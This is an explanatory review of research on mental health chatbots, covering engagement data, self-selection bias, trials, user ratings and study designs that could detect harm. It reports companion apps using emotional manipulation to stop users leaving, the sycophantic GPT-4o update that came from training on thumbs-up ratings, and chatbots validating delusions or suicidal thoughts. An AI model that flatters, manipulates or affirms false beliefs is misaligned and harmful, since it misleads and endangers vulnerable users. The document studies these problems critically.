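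Usage is also worth tracking, because a tool can't help people who don't use it. Returning to a chatbot takes time, so it can be better evidence of benefit than a polite survey answer. Someone who says a chatbot helped but never opens it again probably didn't get much from it. In CBT, patients who do more homework between sessions tend to do better.

Early dropout is a known weakness of mental health apps and other self-help material. In *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, which reports the January trial, people opened the workbook 1.8 times on average in the first week and 0.2 times in the sixth. App use was higher but also fell, from 2.9 times a week to 1.0 and from about 21 minutes a week to 5. By the sixth week, most people had largely stopped using the workbook or app, but 83% of each group still answered that week's survey, which the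 researchers paid them to do.

### A therapy app against a workbook

McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues tested Limbic Care, an app that uses a language model to take people through CBT exercises and also offers open-ended conversation. They recruited 540 US adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression who were not in therapy. They randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a workbook that covered the same CBT course in text and pictures. They encouraged both groups to use the material four times a week but did not pay them to do so.

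| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in anxiety (GAD-7) | 2.46 points | 3.13 points |
| Fall in depression (PHQ-9) | 2.67 points | 2.68 points |

Symptoms fell at about the same rate in both groups. Based on the confidence intervals, the app's advantage over six weeks was at most about 0.4 points on the GAD-7 and 0.9 points on the PHQ-9, so the extra use is unlikely to have brought a large average benefit.

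Users' opinions were a better guide to outcomes than the time they spent. People found the app easier to use and more personal than the workbook, but they did not rate it as significantly more useful or satisfying. As in the trials with active controls, ratings and outcomes agreed when researchers compared randomized groups. The results would have looked more favorable to Limbic from the feedback inside its app, where users marked 615 conversations as helpful, 105 as unhelpful and one as harmful.

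Minutes on the app and minutes on the workbook are not quite equivalent, because talking through an exercise takes longer than reading it. About 10% of the workbook group printed it out, and the researchers could not track how long those people spent with the paper copy. The trial can't show whether either product worked, because every participant received one or the other. Limbic's staff ran the trial and wrote the workbook, which is a reason for caution, although a company has little motive to make its app look no better than a workbook.

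### The self-selection trap

McFadyen and colleagues then looked for people the app had helped more. In its guided sessions, users explore a problem and get a suggestion for an exercise to match. People who completed more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety. People who had done at least one session also improved more in everyday functioning than people who had made reasonable use of the workbook, but they did not improve more in anxiety, depression or sleep.

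People chose whether to do the guided sessions, and those who did may have been more likely to improve anyway. Their improvement is therefore not enough to show that the sessions work or that Limbic should steer everyone towards them.

Suppose that 100 people use an app and that its guided sessions have no effect. Forty of the users are highly motivated. They sleep regular hours and see their friends, and their anxiety will fall by 4 points whatever the app does. The other 60 will improve by 2 points. Guided sessions take effort, so 30 of the motivated users try them but only 15 of the others do. The average improvement among people who tried them is

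(30 × 4 + 15 × 2) / 45 = 3.3 points,

and among people who did not it is

(10 × 4 + 45 × 2) / 55 = 2.4 points.

The useless feature appears to add almost a point. Its users could also honestly report that they did the guided sessions and got better.

Improvement can also lead to more engagement, because someone whose anxiety has started to ease may find it easier to sit through a session. McFadyen and colleagues compared guided-session users with workbook readers, adjusting for the time people had spent and for known differences between the groups, but they could not adjust for motivation they had not measured. They acknowledge this and suggest giving only some users, chosen at random, access to the feature.

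Total use has the same problem. In both groups, people who spent longer than average on their material improved by roughly 0.9 points more on the GAD-7 over six weeks. The researchers took this as a sign that the material had some effect and that the improvement was not just regression to the mean. But if extra minutes caused extra improvement, the app group should have improved more than the other group, and it didn't.

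The researchers had seen a similar gap before the trial, in the records of 240 patients receiving CBT from England's National Health Service, which they used to decide how many people to recruit. Patients who had chosen to install Limbic Care improved by 0.8 points more on the GAD-7 than those who had never logged in. When the trial assigned the app at random, no such advantage appeared. The app may work better alongside a therapist, as these patients used it, but self-selection alone could produce a gap of that size.

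### What heavy use can mean

Four people who each talk to a chatbot for an hour a day have the same usage figures, whether or not it is helping them. One may be working through CBT exercises and getting better. Another may be talking more because his depression has worsened and he can't sleep. A student may open the app out of habit, as she used to open Instagram. The fourth may no longer feel able to answer a text from her sister without asking the chatbot first. A fall in use is just as ambiguous, since people leave both when they feel better and when they give up.

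In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) compared a random sample of people who used ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode, its spoken conversation feature, with "power users", who had been among the feature's 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. They used a language model to check more than 3 million conversations for signs of loneliness, dependence, affection and so on, without anyone reading them. In November 2024 they also surveyed both groups, and 2,333 people from the random sample and 1,743 power users replied.

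Power users' conversations generally contained more of these emotional signs. In the survey, they were slightly more likely to consider ChatGPT a friend, to find talking to it more comfortable than talking face to face, and to be upset if its voice or personality changed. But most people in both groups did not see ChatGPT as a friend.

OpenAI reports that even among the heaviest ChatGPT users, only a small group had emotional conversations a large part of the time, and that these people were significantly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend. The averages hid this group. Minutes of use don't identify them either, because someone who practises Spanish aloud for an hour every evening could rank as high as someone who has nobody else to talk to.

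Very heavy users had more signs of dependence, but the analysis can't show whether the heavy use or the dependence came first, and it didn't measure symptoms. The survey probably missed some of the most relevant users, because it appeared as a pop-up on ChatGPT's website that people could ignore, and voice mode was at first available only on phones.

### Keeping people who want to leave

Some of the time people spend on companion apps comes after they have tried to stop. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp point out in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) that the apps' makers have a reason to prolong conversations because they earn money from advertising, subscriptions and purchases. They tested how six popular apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations with each app, a language model played the user, exchanged four messages with the companion and then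 said it was leaving.

In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. These replies included complaints that the user was leaving too soon, claims that the companion would suffer, and hints at a secret or a selfie. Flourish, a wellness app from a company with a legal commitment to public benefit, never used such pressure, so companion apps evidently don't have to.

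De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 US adults chat with a companion for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The type of reply the companion gave was chosen at random. After an ordinary farewell, people stayed for an average of 15.9 seconds and sent 0.23 more messages. When the companion said it wanted to tell them one more thing, they stayed for 97.8 seconds and sent 3.60 messages. Four other manipulative replies kept people for between 42 and 63 seconds.

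Enjoyment did not explain the extra time. In a second experiment with 1,160 people, those who were promised one more thing were more curious than those who got an ordinary farewell, but they did not expect to enjoy the rest of the conversation any more. The researchers read a sample of the first experiment's conversations in which people had kept writing after a manipulative reply. About three-quarters of these people said again that they wanted to leave, and many seemed to be staying out of politeness.

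Complaints might not alert a company to the problem either. When other participants read a short exchange ending in the "one more thing" reply, they recognized it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. But they were no more likely to say they would stop using the app or warn others about it. Cruder tactics, such as a companion grabbing the user's arm, did put people off.

An extra 80 seconds is not much, and the participants were paid volunteers who said goodbye when the researchers told them to. The experiments did not measure mood or loneliness afterwards. They are good evidence that an app can increase use without giving people anything they enjoy, but not that the extra time hurts them.

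### Which conversations people rate well

Companies can also compare ratings with what the AI said. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this for Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. They had AI models classify conversations by their potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. For example, Claude might confirm a user's suspicion that her neighbours are spying on her, tell her that her boyfriend is a narcissist, or write a break-up message for her to send unchanged.

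Anthropic reports that severe potential for distortion was rare among 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. About 1 in 1,300 had severe potential to distort users' beliefs, 1 in 2,100 their value judgements and 1 in 6,000 their actions. Moderate potential was more common, especially in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, around 8% of which had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion.

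To study ratings, the researchers used a separate sample of about 564,000 conversations that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were thumbs-up, and the rate was higher for conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, value judgements or actions.

The researchers also looked for signs that the distortion had really happened. The thumbs-up rate was well below 79.8% when users appeared to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. The rate was above 79.8% when users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. A man who regrets the message he sent his ex-girlfriend can see that something went wrong, but one who now believes that the police are following him has reason to be grateful, because he thinks Claude has helped him discover the truth.

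Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases. They recognized unwanted actions partly by expressions of regret, and people who express regret are unlikely to give a thumbs-up. They would have missed people who regretted a message but never returned to say so. They recognized false beliefs partly by remarks such as "you've opened my eyes", which come from satisfied users.

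Timing may also explain some of the higher ratings for conversations with potential for distortion. The overall thumbs-up rate rose from about 73% in December 2024 to 84% in October 2025, and these conversations became more common over the same period. If they were twice as common from May 2025 onwards as before, their expected thumbs-up rate would be about 80.7%, roughly one percentage point above the overall rate, even with users indifferent to distortion.

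Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may be unusually pleased or annoyed. No one knows how the same people would have rated a more careful reply. The AI classifiers also made mistakes, and a conversation with potential for distortion may not be harmful, since someone who lets Claude make a decision for her may still get good advice. Sharma and colleagues' comparison is therefore only suggestive evidence of what users prefer. It is stronger evidence that a thumbs-up doesn't rule out a serious problem, because some people who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave one.

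### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged that the model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing the update three days later.

User ratings contributed to the problem during training. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which scores a model's replies and makes the model more likely to write ones that score well. The scores combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct and safe. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

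Ratings then helped the update pass testing. The people who tried it seemed to like it, and OpenAI's automated tests looked good, though none of the tests it required before a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's forum, reproduces an earlier statement that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

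OpenAI has not published an experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up data. It had changed several things at once, including how the model used its memory of past conversations, and it called its explanation an early assessment. The episode therefore doesn't show that ratings alone made the model sycophantic. But a company has little reason to exaggerate its own mistake, and the explanation fits the experiments in which people gave flattering replies higher ratings.

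Afterwards, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its launch process and give more weight to what its expert testers noticed. It also promised to delay a launch if a model had problems with its behaviour or personality, even when user tests looked good, to let some users try new models early, and to announce even subtle updates.

### How training on ratings weakens them

A rating is a proxy, something a company measures because it can't easily measure what it cares about. Proxies tend to become less reliable once people optimize for them, a pattern known as Goodhart's law after the economist Charles Goodhart. A school that rewards teachers for exam results may get better teaching, but it may also get more coaching for the exam, which makes the results a worse measure of what pupils know.

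A thumbs-up could be weak evidence that a chatbot's reply helped. Suppose that half of its replies really help, and that users give a thumbs-up to 90% of those and 60% of the rest. The likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.60 = 1.5, so a thumbs-up raises the probability that a reply helped from 50% to only 60%.

The company now trains the model to earn more thumbs-ups. It could do this by making unhelpful replies helpful, but making them more flattering is easier. If training only makes them more flattering, and 85% of unhelpful replies now get a thumbs-up, the overall thumbs-up rate rises from 75% to 87.5%, even though the chatbot helps no more often than before. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.90 / 0.85, or about 1.06, so a thumbs-up now raises the probability that a reply helped only from 50% to 51%.

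A company can weaken a measure in this way without training on it directly. If it tries many versions of a companion app and keeps the one people use longest, it may end up with one that makes leaving awkward, even if nobody intended that. Minutes of use would then be weaker evidence that people value the app.

Training on people's preferences doesn't necessarily make a model more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, a program that predicts which replies people would favour. Companies use these programs to score replies in training. Anthropic had trained this one to favour honest and harmless replies as well as helpful ones. The researchers had Claude write 32 replies to each of 360 invented conversations in which a user invited it to confirm a dubious belief or take over a decision. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest made little difference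 to how likely Claude was to go along with the user.

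## Cohorts, health records and case reports

In a 2025 study of Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support, about 95% of the users who reported on their personal goals said they had made progress within six weeks. Yet the symptoms of nearly half the participants hardly changed.

Studies outside trials can follow people who use a chatbot as they normally would, and can include patients too ill for most trials. But because researchers did not randomly assign people to use the chatbot, they need another way to estimate what would have happened without it. Some of these studies have no comparison group.

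### Before and after Ash

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health*, studied 305 US adults who had responded to adverts for Ash on Meta, scored at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start, and completed at least one later assessment. Ash's maker, Slingshot AI, collected the data as part of its own quality checks, and two of the four researchers worked there.

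The average PHQ-9 score fell from 15.5 to 10.8 after six weeks and 10.2 after ten, an effect size of 0.93. The average GAD-7 score fell from 13.1 to 9.4. These changes are measured against users' own earlier scores, so they are not comparable with the differences between groups that trials report.

Much of this improvement would be expected without Ash. People with depression on Therabot's waiting list also started at about 15.5, and their scores fell by 4.22 points in eight weeks, compared with 5.3 points in ten weeks for Ash's users. If the two groups were alike, about 80% of the improvement would have happened anyway, but this is a rough estimate because they may have differed. Still, regression to the mean is likely because Hull and colleagues selected people with high scores, and about a quarter of the participants were also in psychotherapy and more than a third were taking psychiatric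 medication.

Hull and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control group. They argue that Ash probably had some effect because its users' improvement exceeded three benchmarks from other research, including an average improvement of 16% in the control groups of psychotherapy trials. Depression scores fell by 34% among Ash's users, but they also fell by about 27% among people on Therabot's waiting list, who would therefore have passed the same test.

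The study also provides little information about people who gave up early. Slingshot had 1,808 user records. Many of the people left out may have had mild symptoms or needed more urgent care, but the researchers also excluded anyone who never completed a second assessment. Only 3.8% of participants deteriorated on the PHQ-9 by week ten, but that figure would not include a user who felt worse after a few days and deleted the app.

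### Progress on goals without fewer symptoms

At six weeks, 61.9% of users said they had made progress on their goals, 33.5% said they had achieved them completely, and 4.6% said they had made no progress. The researchers also used a statistical model to group participants by how their depression, anxiety, social support and daily activity had changed. It placed 9.5% in a group that improved rapidly, 42.3% in one that improved gradually, and 48.2% in one that hardly changed.

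If everyone had answered the question about goals, the overlap would have been at least

95.4% + 48.2% − 100% = 43.6%.

More than four in ten participants would then have reported progress even though their symptoms had barely changed. The real share could be lower because many people had stopped answering by then, but their last recorded symptom scores were similar to those of the people who continued.

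Some of this progress was probably real. A man whose goal was to call his brother every week can achieve it and still be depressed. But the goal reports would have badly misled anyone who used them to judge whether Ash relieved depression.

Ratings of therapeutic alliance were more closely related to symptoms. Participants who rated their alliance with Ash higher in the second week were more likely to be in the groups that improved. But by then the fastest improvers had, on average, already dropped below the clinical cutoff, so their high ratings may have reflected relief they already felt. The finding therefore doesn't establish that alliance comes before improvement, and the Kai trial didn't either. Participants whose symptoms hardly changed still gave an average alliance rating of about 3.5 out of 5, close to the average among Therabot's users.

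A later Ash study did not select people with high symptom scores, and it found much smaller changes. *Functional outcomes and naturalistic engagement with a purpose-built conversational AI* (Van Swearingen, Hull and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,284 new users who completed questionnaires at the start and after four weeks. Average life satisfaction rose from 4.96 to 5.46 out of 10, and sleep quality from 4.38 to 5.02. The effect sizes for everyday functioning ranged from 0.14 to 0.26. Users had less room to improve than those in the first study, and the measures differed, so regression to the mean may explain only part of the difference in results. Low use doesn't explain the smaller changes, since the median user spent 39 hours with Ash.

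Van Swearingen and colleagues also checked whether a flattering chatbot had inflated users' opinions of themselves, a harm that satisfied users might not report. They asked people how far they agreed that "I have special abilities that others do not". The average answer stayed at about 2.2 on a scale from 1 to 4. This is reassuring about the typical user who stayed, but a few people could have become grandiose without noticeably changing the average.

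### Why AI users may be more depressed

In surveys, people who use AI more are often more depressed. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) analysed the largest recent survey of this kind in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*. Of the 20,847 respondents, 10.3% used generative AI at least daily (HealthDay, *Greater generative AI use tied to more depressive symptoms*, 2026). Daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression (Malay Mail, 2026), and among people aged 45 to 64 the odds were 50% higher (HMP Global Learning Network).

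If 20% of other adults were at least moderately depressed, a 30% increase in odds would put the rate among daily users at only about 24.5%. The survey also counted any use of generative AI, so many daily users may have been writing code or emails rather than seeking support.

Depression may lead people to use AI, rather than the other way round. This is called reverse causation, and it can make a helpful chatbot look harmful. Suppose that 200 people out of 1,000 are depressed. A hundred of them start using a chatbot, as do 80 of the 800 who are not depressed. The chatbot cures 20 of its depressed users and harms nobody. A survey would then find depression in

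80 / 180 = 44% of users

and

100 / 820 = 12% of everyone else.

The users would look more than three times as likely to be depressed, although the only thing the chatbot had done was help.

Comparing users with non-users can also make a chatbot look better than it is. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active Ash users with people who registered but didn't become active. The active users reported better mental and physical health, less use of acute care and better functioning at work. They may have had more energy to begin with, since someone who is very depressed may download an app and never open it. The researchers say their results can't show that using Ash caused the differences.

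### Surveys that follow people over time

Following the same people over time helps to show whether AI use or depressive symptoms came first. In *Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes*, Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026) used earlier surveys, from June 2024 to January 2025, to imitate a randomized trial. They treated people who used AI several times a week or more as the treatment group, weighted the data to make the groups more alike, and compared how their PHQ-9 scores changed.

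Frequent users scored 0.18 points better than the other group, a tiny difference that could easily be due to chance. The confidence interval ran from 0.94 points in their favour to 0.59 points against them, which makes a large average harm unlikely. But only 16% of the original respondents returned for the follow-up, and the study again covered all kinds of AI use. Perlis and colleagues say they can't rule out harm to vulnerable people.

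Research on younger people also suggests that distress can precede dependence on chatbots. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that surveyed 3,843 adolescents twice. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on chatbots, but dependence did not predict later anxiety or depression. The evidence on loneliness is less clear, since the review also cites a meta-analysis of 21 papers that found a relationship in both directions.

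### Feeling supported by AI and feeling well

*Affective and Functional Needs in AI Use* (Wang-Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,090 people in China about the kinds of support they got from AI and sorted them into five groups. The 378 people who got the most emotional support and companionship from AI had the lowest average well-being, 1.73, and reported the least support from other people. Average well-being was highest, at 3.60, among the 154 people who got little support of any kind from AI.

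The people who felt most emotionally supported by AI were doing worst. Wang-Sun and colleagues tentatively suggest that these people may have turned to AI because they had nobody else. The researchers did not test whether feeling supported and doing badly were correlated, or whether either caused the other.

The gap calls for caution because it is about three times the standard deviation within either group, far larger than any effect in the chatbot trials. The group that relied most on AI for emotional support also reported the least need for support from other people, which is odd if unmet need had driven them to AI. They may have given up on other people, but the groups may also have used the answer scales differently.

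### Replika users on Reddit

A quasi-experiment compares people who did and did not receive something when researchers could not assign it at random. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used this approach to study Replika in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*. They looked for Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their posts from the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

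They matched 1,984 of these people with users of chatbots such as ChatGPT, users of voice assistants such as Alexa, and people who had not posted about AI assistants. The groups had similar posting habits, vocabulary and signs of distress beforehand. Software then estimated what share of each person's posts expressed loneliness, depression or suicidal thoughts. The researchers calculated

(Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before).

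This removes fixed differences between the groups and changes that affected both equally. The table shows the result in percentage points. A positive number means such language increased more, or fell less, among Replika users.

| Language in posts | Compared with chatbot users | Compared with voice assistant users | Compared with people not posting about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
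| Depression | 1.28 | 1.83 | 1.67 |
| Suicidal thoughts | 1.39 | 0.95 | 0.61 |

All nine differences were statistically significant, but the difference in lonely language arose mostly because it became less common in the comparison groups. It hardly increased among Replika users. Suicidal language, however, rose among Replika users and fell in the other groups.

Matching could have produced some of this pattern. If Replika users are usually lonelier than other Reddit users, the researchers would have had to match them with unusually lonely members of the comparison group. Those people would probably drift back towards their group's lower average even if Replika had no effect. A breakup or a death could also have led someone both to try Replika and to write more about being lonely.

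Language is also an imperfect measure of feeling. Someone who joins a Replika forum may write more about loneliness because they have found a place to discuss it, even if they feel no lonelier. Yuan and colleagues interpret some other changes, such as more expression of grief, as signs that people were working through difficult emotions.

They also interviewed 18 users of AI companions, most of whom described comfort, companionship or a chance to speak without being judged. One young woman said Replika had taught her to stop rushing decisions and had changed her for the better. She also said she no longer saw the need for friends: "I feel like Replika is enough for me." When she tried to put human company first, she usually ended up in bed, chatting with Replika.

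Her account shows how a person can value a companion for good reasons while withdrawing from other people. But Yuan and colleagues recruited the interviewees separately from the Reddit users they had tracked, so the study can't show whether the people whose language became more distressed also praised Replika.

### Danish psychiatric records

Health records contain a clinician's view of a patient, which doesn't depend on whether the patient liked the chatbot. *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, a study led by the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard, used records from psychiatric services in the Central Denmark Region. According to Aarhus University's *New research*, his team searched the records of nearly 54,000 patients for words such as "chatbot" and "ChatGPT".

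According to PsyPost, the search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes and identified 38 patients whose chatbot use might have harmed them. Worsening delusions were the most common problem, in 11 patients. Others had suicidal thoughts or eating disorders that chatbot use might have made worse. Some patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as trying to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

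*Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use* describes these as reports "compatible with" harm, and Aarhus University says the study did not establish cause. Worsening psychosis may itself lead a patient to spend more time with a chatbot.

The study also can't show how common harm is. Dividing 38 by 54,000 gives about 1 in 1,400, but nobody knows how many of the 54,000 used a chatbot or how many harmed patients never mentioned one. If 18,000 used chatbots and the notes recorded every case of harm, the rate would be 0.2%. If the notes recorded only one case in 50, it would be over 10%. Dividing by the 126 patients instead gives 30%, but staff probably had more reason to mention a chatbot when it seemed to be causing trouble.

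Østergaard thinks the 38 cases are only "the tip of the iceberg", and he may be right that many have gone unnoticed. The number of notes about possible harm rose over time, but he attributes part of this to staff becoming more aware of chatbots.

### Why someone with a delusion may praise a chatbot

Case reports give more detail about individual patients. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He avoided drinking water for fear of dissolving the messages. Doctors diagnosed a first episode of psychosis and prescribed an antipsychotic, but he had improved little after six weeks. His parents said he had become more secretive, and he had begun to spend most evenings alone with an AI chatbot.

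A man in his position might well call the chatbot helpful, just as the Claude users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave a thumbs-up. If he is sure the mission is real, a chatbot that discusses it seriously is helping him with the most important thing in his life, while his doctors and parents seem to be getting in the way. Someone with an eating disorder could likewise be grateful for advice on eating less, because it helps her do what she wants.

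Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusions may develop when a vulnerable person uses a chatbot intensively and it agrees too readily or makes things up. This is plausible, but the young man's case can't confirm it, since he had psychotic symptoms before his chatbot use escalated. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, another case report, the doctors thought the chatbot was one of several factors but not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use AI, points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is not an established diagnosis and that existing evidence can't show that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

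Case reports can't show how often harm occurs either. Doctors write up cases because they are striking, and don't count the people who had similar conversations and came to no harm. But a case report can prompt other doctors to ask about chatbots, and a detailed one can suggest what to look for in a larger study.

### Allegations in court

Several lawsuits allege that chatbots reinforced vulnerable users' suicidal thoughts and that the users then killed themselves. Diel and colleagues say that no court had ruled on these allegations. A lawsuit can bring out evidence that doctors rarely see, such as complete chat logs, but its purpose is to decide who was responsible in one case.

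The number of lawsuits is weak evidence of the risk to a typical user. Diel and colleagues cite an estimate from OpenAI that more than a million ChatGPT users, about 0.15%, show signs of severe mental distress. Among that many distressed people, some would die by suicide even if ChatGPT had no effect on them. Some of the allegations may still be true. Researchers would need to compare chatbot users with similar non-users to find out whether chatbots raise the risk of suicide.

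### A review of 119 papers on harm

Diel and colleagues reviewed 119 papers on how chatbots based on language models might harm mental health. They list 22 kinds of risk or harm, including reinforced delusions, emotional dependence, bad advice, breaches of privacy and the sudden loss of a chatbot someone relied on.

That list comes from 32 papers that discuss possible harms without reporting new data. A harm can appear in many papers because it is easy to imagine, so the number of mentions doesn't show how often it happens. Diel and colleagues say it remains unclear how often these harms occur and how they affect users.

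The other papers leave much of this gap unfilled. Of the 29 that tested chatbots as mental health support, 18 examined replies to test questions, often from invented patients. These studies show that chatbots can give dangerous answers, but not how often real users receive such answers or what those users do next. Another 36 papers concerned dependence on AI, and most of their evidence was correlational. Six of the seven papers on AI and psychosis were theoretical.

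Diel and colleagues deliberately left out papers about benefits, and they warn readers not to conclude that chatbots do more harm than good. They also did not assess the quality of the papers they included.

Health records and case reports miss benefits for a different reason. A psychiatrist who learns that a chatbot encouraged a patient's delusion will probably record it, but a patient who gets through a bad night by talking to a chatbot and never goes to hospital may leave no record.

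## Study designs that could detect harm among satisfied users

A chatbot could leave every user more depressed than they would have been without it, even as their average symptom score improved. In the earlier example of regression to the mean, people who signed up with a score of 16 on a symptom scale would average about 13 a month later without treatment. If the chatbot added two points to everyone's score, they would average 15. About 60% would still score lower than when they signed up, and could honestly say they felt better.

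Detecting harm among satisfied users requires a comparison group. But even randomized trials can miss it, especially if it affects a small share of users.

### How studies miss harm

A good average can hide a minority who get worse. Suppose 90 out of 100 chatbot users improve by 4 points and the other 10 worsen by 8, for an average improvement of 2.8 points. If everyone in the control group improves by 2 points, the chatbot group has the better average even though the chatbot hurt one user in ten.

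Dropouts can conceal harm too. Suppose that researchers assign 1,200 people to a chatbot and 240 of them don't answer the last questionnaire. If 6% of those who answered have got worse, but 20% of those who didn't, the true rate is

(0.06 × 960 + 0.20 × 240) / 1,200 = 8.8%.

A trial that counted only the people who answered would report 6%.

Researchers also miss harms they don't measure. According to *Research Into Digital Health Intervention for Mental Health*, the US National Eating Disorders Association had to remove a chatbot from its helpline after it began giving advice such as limiting calories. A trial that measured only depression could have missed this. *Identifying and Categorizing Adverse Events in Trials of Digital Mental Health Interventions* (Gómez Bergin, Valentine and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 23 registered trials. Only 26% reported the number of adverse events (unwanted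 medical or psychological problems during the trial) in their main findings, and 17% examined whether the treatment caused them.

Harm can also appear after a study ends. A four-month follow-up of the road accident patients described earlier showed only that debriefing had not helped them, but three years after the debriefing they were clearly worse off.

Finally, a person can be satisfied with a chatbot even though their symptoms have worsened. The table below uses invented figures for 1,000 people who have used a chatbot for six months. "Reliably worse" means that a person's symptoms have worsened by more than measurement error would explain.

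| | Reliably worse | Not reliably worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 72 | 828 | 900 |
| Not satisfied | 18 | 82 | 100 |
| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Only 8% of the satisfied users got worse, but they make up 80% of all users who got worse, so a company that investigated only complaints would miss them.

In a hypothetical trial, 90 of 1,000 people given a chatbot get worse, of whom 18 are dissatisfied with it and 72 are satisfied. Some of the 90 would have got worse anyway. If 60 of 1,000 people in a randomized control group also get worse, the chatbot made at least 30 people worse, and more if it protected others. Nobody can tell which people it harmed, but at most 18 of them were dissatisfied, so at least 12 were satisfied. Researchers can make this calculation for any randomized trial that records both satisfaction and deterioration, although in a small trial the result could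 easily be due to chance.

### When a worse score counts as deterioration

Scores go up and down even when a person's symptoms stay the same. The reliable change index (RCI) compares a change with the amount of error in the questionnaire:

RCI = (after − before) / (SD × √2 × √(1 − r))

Here SD is the standard deviation and r is the questionnaire's reliability, which would be 1 if it had no measurement error. A change counts as reliable if the index is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because error alone would produce a value this large only about 5% of the time. With a standard deviation of 5 and a reliability of 0.85, the bottom of the fraction is about 2.74, so a change must exceed 1.96 × 2.74, or about 5.4 points. PHQ-9 scores are whole numbers, so a person would have to get worse by at least six points for the change to count as reliable.

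Under this rule, a three-point worsening doesn't count as harm, even if a chatbot causes it in thousands of people, so researchers should also compare average scores. The rule also can't detect reliable deterioration in anyone who starts at 22 or above on the PHQ-9, because the highest possible score is 27. For the most severely depressed users, researchers need other signs of harm, such as hospital admissions.

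A low rate of deterioration also means little without a control group. If a chatbot worsened everyone's score by two points in the opening example, only about 4% of users would get reliably worse, compared with about 1% without it. Researchers running a before-and-after study would see only the 4% and might find it reassuring. Ash's similar rate of 3.8% is therefore weak evidence that it is safe.

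### How many people a trial needs

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in deterioration from a rate p₁ to a rate p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, a trial needs roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people in each group. In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, about 6% to 8% of people deteriorated whatever they had discussed. If a chatbot raised the rate from 6% to 9%, the trial would need

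7.84 × (0.0564 + 0.0819) / 0.03² ≈ 1,200

people in each group.

Most chatbot trials are far smaller. A trial the size of Therabot's, with about 105 people in each group, would detect this rise only about 13% of the time, even though the chatbot would be harming three in every hundred users.

Detecting rarer harms requires much larger studies. To detect a doubling in hospital admissions from 0.1% to 0.2%, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group. Finding no cases in a small trial is only weak evidence of safety. If none of 106 users attempts suicide, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 / 106, or 2.8%.

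### Masked interviews and complete follow-up

In a trial with an active control, clinicians who don't know which group participants are in can interview them. The clinicians may notice problems that participants don't recognize in themselves, such as a delusion, which the PHQ-9 doesn't cover. But participants may mention the chatbot during the interview, so researchers should ask the clinicians to guess each participant's group and check whether their guesses are better than chance.

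A convincing sham chatbot is hard to build, and comparing a chatbot with an active control can miss any harm that both cause. If both keep people up until two in the morning, the comparison will show no difference in sleep. A trial designed to detect harm therefore also needs a group without a chatbot.

Researchers often ask staff to judge whether the treatment caused each adverse event. *Adverse Events Reporting in Digital Interventions Evaluations for Psychosis* collected 593 reports from 18 evaluations, whose researchers judged only 29 (4.9%) to be related to the treatment or the trial. This is somewhat reassuring, but a clinician deciding whether a chatbot caused a relapse, like a user deciding whether it caused her recovery, doesn't know what would have happened without it. Comparing the number of relapses in the treatment and control groups avoids the need to judge each case.

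Researchers should also try to survey everyone they assigned to a group, including people who stopped using the product on the second day. This can detect harm that drives users away. The Limbic trial showed that people who stop using a product may still answer surveys about their health. But those who are hardest to reach may be in the most trouble.

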